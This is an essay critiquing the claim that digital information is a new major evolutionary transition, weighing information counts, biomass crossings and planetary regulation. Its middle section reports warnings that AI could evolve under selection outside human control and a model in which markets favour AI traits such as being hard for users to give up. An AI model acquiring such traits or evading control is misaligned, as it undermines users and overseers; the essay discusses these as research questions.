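In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight *major transitions* in evolution. Two examples are the origin of complex cells and the origin of human language. Gillings and colleagues extend the idea in four steps:

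1. Each transition brought a new way to store and copy information, and depended on the one before.
2. Digital code can evolve too, because it is copied, varies, is selected and has effects on the world.
3. The amount of it is growing to the scale of the biosphere.
4. Another transition is therefore under way, and it will end in competition with biological life or in fusion with it.

Most of their evidence is for the second step. Copying RNA introduces an error every 10^4 to 10^6 letters, and copying DNA introduces one every 10^8 to 10^10. Digital copying can be accurate to one error in 10^17 bits. New digital variants therefore come mostly from recombining existing data, and there is far more digital data to recombine than any genome contains. The largest known genome would fill only half the storage of a 2015 smartphone.

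Selection works through sharing, since videos that people pass on become more common. Because people usually edit digital information on purpose, Gillings and colleagues call its evolution more Lamarckian than Darwinian, after Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Digital code also acts on the world, for example when algorithms set prices or fly planes.

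Gillings and his coauthors think the fusion of people and machines could produce a larger unit in which the two divide the work. They cite cochlear implants and the one in three American marriages that begin online as early signs. But either partner in a symbiosis can exploit the other, and Gillings warned in a Macquarie University press release that this one could become parasitic.

### Does the quantity do any work?

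The third step is the weakest. Gillings and colleagues say that artificial information processing has matched the rates of living things, but their evidence compares the world's computers with a single human brain. Even the estimate based on counting nucleotides, one of the lowest for the biosphere, is about five million times the world's installed computing power. They expected digital storage to match the biosphere's in about 110 years, but that now looks more like 200 years away.

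Earlier transitions didn't wait for the new kind of information to catch up with the old. Gillings and colleagues date the cultural transition to about 100,000 years ago, when there were fewer than 10^7 people. At their figure of 10^12 bytes per brain, those people could have remembered at most

10^7 × 10^12 = 10^19 bytes,

or about 10^-18 of the information in today's DNA. Complex cells have never caught up in numbers either, since bacteria and archaea still outnumber them about a thousand to one.

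Machines could also reach the threshold without any transition. If someone filled enough hard drives with copies of one film, digital storage would exceed the information in all the DNA on Earth without changing anything about life.

Quantity does matter within a single genome, because copying errors limit how long a useful message can be:

errors per copy = length × error rate.

An average bacterial genome has 3.2 million letters. At a typical RNA error rate of 10^-5 per letter, each copy would contain about 32 mistakes, and useful genes would soon decay. At 10^-9, a typical rate for DNA, only about one copy in 300 contains a mistake. More accurate copying made larger genomes possible, regardless of how much DNA the planet held.

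Selection acts on more variants in a larger population of bacteria, and this is the best case for using the planetary total. But most stored data doesn't affect how often it is copied. Security footage, for example, has no such effect. The relevant population would be programs whose behaviour affects their own spread, which are a tiny and unmeasured part of digital storage.

Work on the evolution of minds also gives little support to the idea that total computing power matters. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five major transitions in animal nervous systems, each of which produced a different computational architecture that allowed new kinds of cognition to evolve. On this account, a transition depends on a change in how nervous systems are organised, so having more nervous systems of the same kind wouldn't count as a transition.

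So the argument has to rest on digital code being a new kind of replicator. Matching the biosphere won't make it one, and if it is one, the transition could happen long before machines reach that point.

### What would count as a new individual?

In many transitions, things that once reproduced independently could afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole, a feature missing from Gillings and colleagues' list of properties. The complex cell, for example, probably began as a union of a bacterium and an archaeon that had lived separately. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) reports that critics found the original eight transitions too miscellaneous, and that the theory is now mainly about the emergence of new evolutionary individuals.

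The biologist Paul Rainey draws the same distinction in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Some transitions only change how information is stored and transmitted, while others also create a new, higher-level unit on which selection can act. Digital technology has clearly changed how information is stored and transmitted, but the fusion that Gillings and colleagues describe would also need to create such a unit.

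*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) presents such a transition as a speculative possibility. For that to happen, combined human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* They don't do so today. The child of two people who depend heavily on AI inherits their genes, but grows up with the AI models that companies sell at the time. People can also still have children without computers, whereas the ancestors of the complex cell lost the ability to reproduce independently.

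We also can't assume that another transition is due just because there have been several. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought these transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

### Copying without people

One objection is that digital systems can't reproduce without people, who supply the electricity and build the chips. Gillings and colleagues reply that plants and animals can't reproduce without energy either. The comparison is weak because animals find their own food, whereas no computer builds its own power station.

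Something can evolve even if it depends on a host. Flu viruses need our cells to copy them, and maize can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, yet both evolve. Computer worms already copy themselves between machines without anyone choosing to make each copy.

Who controls selection matters more. In April 2026, Szathmáry and his colleagues Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they suggest that evolvable AI could become a "Life 2.0".

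The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the evolutionary methods used in leading AI development are a form of domestication, because developers set the tests and control reproduction. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the warning overstates how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin their answer with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle gives a good reason to take precautions but no evidence that the danger is near.

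Some cases fall between breeding and wild evolution. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI behaviour might evolve, and acknowledges that real selection may work through the organisations that develop and deploy AI. Because those organisations compete for customers, the market could favour a trait that no engineer intended, such as being hard for users to give up.

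Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. Such a test would be more useful than a comparison with the biosphere. It might show that a self-copying program of a few gigabytes needs controls, while a data centre full of archived films would not need them despite storing far more data.

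### Upkeep and the choice of unit

Another objection is that most operations in cells are upkeep. Cells spend much of their energy replacing worn-out proteins and moving molecules around, and we wouldn't count the repair of a data centre as computing. Matching the rate of this chemistry wouldn't by itself mean that machines had matched anything we would call thinking.

Defenders of the broad count can reply that no sharp line separates upkeep from problem-solving. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, point to bacteria that communicate, hunt in packs and show simple forms of memory and learning. This is a fair reason to count more than brains, but it doesn't justify counting every chemical bond, since most have nothing to do with hunting or learning.

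Counting only nervous systems shows how much this matters. Cotra estimates that nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Insects add 3 × 10^25 if their neurons compute at the same rate, and people add 8 × 10^24 at the central estimate. The total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, a thousand times installed computing capacity. If that capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it would pass the total after ten doublings, around 2035. Machines would reach this total twenty years before the lower bio-op count, and doing so would take far less power.

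The choice of unit is therefore more than a convention. Choosing the unit in advance makes a forecast testable, but it doesn't make the predicted date important.

Agreement between different measures might have been more convincing. Lingam and colleagues found it intriguing that their crossing date for transmitted information, around 2113, was so close to Gillings and colleagues' date for storage. But more recent growth rates move the storage crossing to the 23rd century, so the agreement was probably a coincidence.

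### Lloyd and Reilly's opposite conclusion

Lloyd and Reilly also compare life's total computation with that of machines, but they conclude that AI is still at an early stage. Because the number of bio-ops in evolution far exceeds the amount of text that language models learn from, they think it is "perhaps too soon" to expect AI to show the efficiency and sophistication of natural intelligence, as seen in the nervous system or in how cells repair DNA.

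This comparison pairs operations with stored data, which exaggerates the gap. If we compare data with data instead, AI's training text is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the human genome, which contains about 1.2 × 10^10 bits.

That last comparison isn't fair to biology either, because a genome works only inside a living cell, which a child also inherits. But it shows that the size of the gap, and even which side is ahead, depends on which quantities we compare.

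Bio-ops also rise with metabolic rate, which makes them a poor guide to sophistication, but Lloyd and Reilly's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Ribosomes work much closer to the physical minimum than chips do, and robots still struggle with tasks that most animals would find easy. Lloyd and Reilly also note that developers are running short of digital training data, and expect this to be a bigger problem for machines that have to move around in the physical world. These are good reasons to think AI has a long way to go in efficiency and physical skill, and they don't depend on the total number of bonds that living things have made and broken.

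### When human-made mass overtook living mass

The mass of human-made objects has probably already passed that of all living things, a similar crossing that avoids the problem of units because both are measured in tonnes. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the dry mass of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, with that of all the solid objects people have made and still use. Human-made mass was 3 percent of living mass in 1900. It has doubled about every 20 years, and the two became equal around 2020.

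Even here, the date depends on whether the mass of living things includes their water and whether human-made mass includes things people have demolished or thrown away.

| Living mass | Human-made mass | Estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | In use, plus waste | 2013 ± 5 |
| Dry | In use | 2020 ± 6 |
| Wet | In use, plus waste | 2031 ± 9 |
| Wet | In use | 2037 ± 10 |

These dates span 24 years, although both sides have the same unit and Elhacham and colleagues know each mass to within about 16 percent.

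The masses of human-made things and living things became equal in 2020, but this had no particular effect. Most human-made mass is concrete and gravel, which come from rock, so it doesn't grow by consuming living things. The biosphere is under pressure, but the ratio of the two masses doesn't cause it. A Cary Institute post connects them, saying we shouldn't be surprised by the pressure when human-made things outweigh all of nature. A tonne of concrete in a city and a tonne of plastic in the sea add equally to human-made mass but do very different kinds of damage.

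People have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since the beginning of agriculture, from about two trillion tonnes to one. Without that loss, human-made mass would have needed almost one more doubling to exceed the biosphere's mass, and the crossing would have come nearly 20 years later. The biosphere's processing rate is a flawed threshold for the same reason. Destroying half of life on Earth would bring the crossing ten months closer without any technological progress.

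Elhacham and colleagues offer the mass comparison as a "symbolic quantitative demarcation" of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which people dominate the Earth's surface. Geologists rejected the Anthropocene as a formal epoch in 2024. The proposal they voted on would have started the epoch in the 1950s, so it didn't use the date of the mass crossing.

Comparisons with nature can be more informative when they involve a process that causes harm. Frank and colleagues report that human activity moves about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million. The excess feeds algae that can use up the oxygen in lakes and coastal waters. But the damage depends on how much phosphorus a particular lake can absorb, so it doesn't begin when the human flow passes the natural one.

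### Regulation rather than size

Frank and colleagues propose a different way to judge how far a technological planet has developed. They adopt the geologist Peter Haff's definition of the technosphere, which includes communication, transport and bureaucracy as well as machines, and ask whether it helps to keep the planet in a state that can support it. They describe four stages:

- **Immature biosphere.** Life exists but has little effect on the air, oceans and rocks.
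- **Mature biosphere.** Life strongly affects the whole planet, and some of its feedbacks may help to keep conditions stable. On Earth, this transition came around the time microbes filled the air with oxygen, about 2.5 billion years ago.
- **Immature technosphere.** Technology changes the planet by accident, in ways that threaten the civilisation that built it. This is where they place us.
- **Mature technosphere.** People deliberately manage their effects on the planet so that both civilisation and the biosphere can last.

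They use a simple model to show what instability means. The important quantity is

γ = *S* × *P* × *N* / (*B* × Δ*T*),

where *S* is how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, *P* is emissions per person, *N* is the largest population the planet can support, *B* is the natural birth rate, and Δ*T* is the warming that the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, people can push the climate past what they can tolerate faster than the population would naturally grow. Lower emissions per person reduce γ, whatever the amount of computing. In one run of the model, the crisis begins only around the year 2800, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

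This view reverses the usual meaning of the biosphere threshold. Matching the low bio-op count by 2055 would take more than a quarter of the sunlight reaching the Earth, even if chips kept improving at their present rate. A civilisation using that much energy for computing might count as very advanced on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they control. But Frank and colleagues say energy capacity alone doesn't make a civilisation mature, so on their account this one would still be immature if it ruined its climate in the process.

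Frank and colleagues also care more about semantic information, the useful kind that Scharf and Witkowski focus on, than about the number of bits. For example, a measurement showing that the ozone layer is thinning takes up very little storage, but it became important because governments responded by restricting the chemicals responsible. They call this a "nascent" example of planetary intelligence, since the decisions still came from separate governments.

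The weakness of their proposal is that nobody has turned it into a measurement. Their chart comparing different stages is only schematic, and it is debatable whether a planet can know anything. Scientists also disagree about how well the biosphere regulates itself. But we can accept the more modest point that a civilisation's survival depends on how it responds to the problems it creates without believing in a planetary mind.

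Computing can help with that response, though the response may not need much computing. In *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, the editor Nathan Gardels hopes AI will help people restore a balance with the biosphere. One of his examples is Aurora, a Microsoft model that predicts weather, air quality and ocean waves better than the systems forecasters now use, with orders of magnitude less computing. Better forecasts are useful, but emissions have kept rising even though governments have had good forecasts of global warming for decades.
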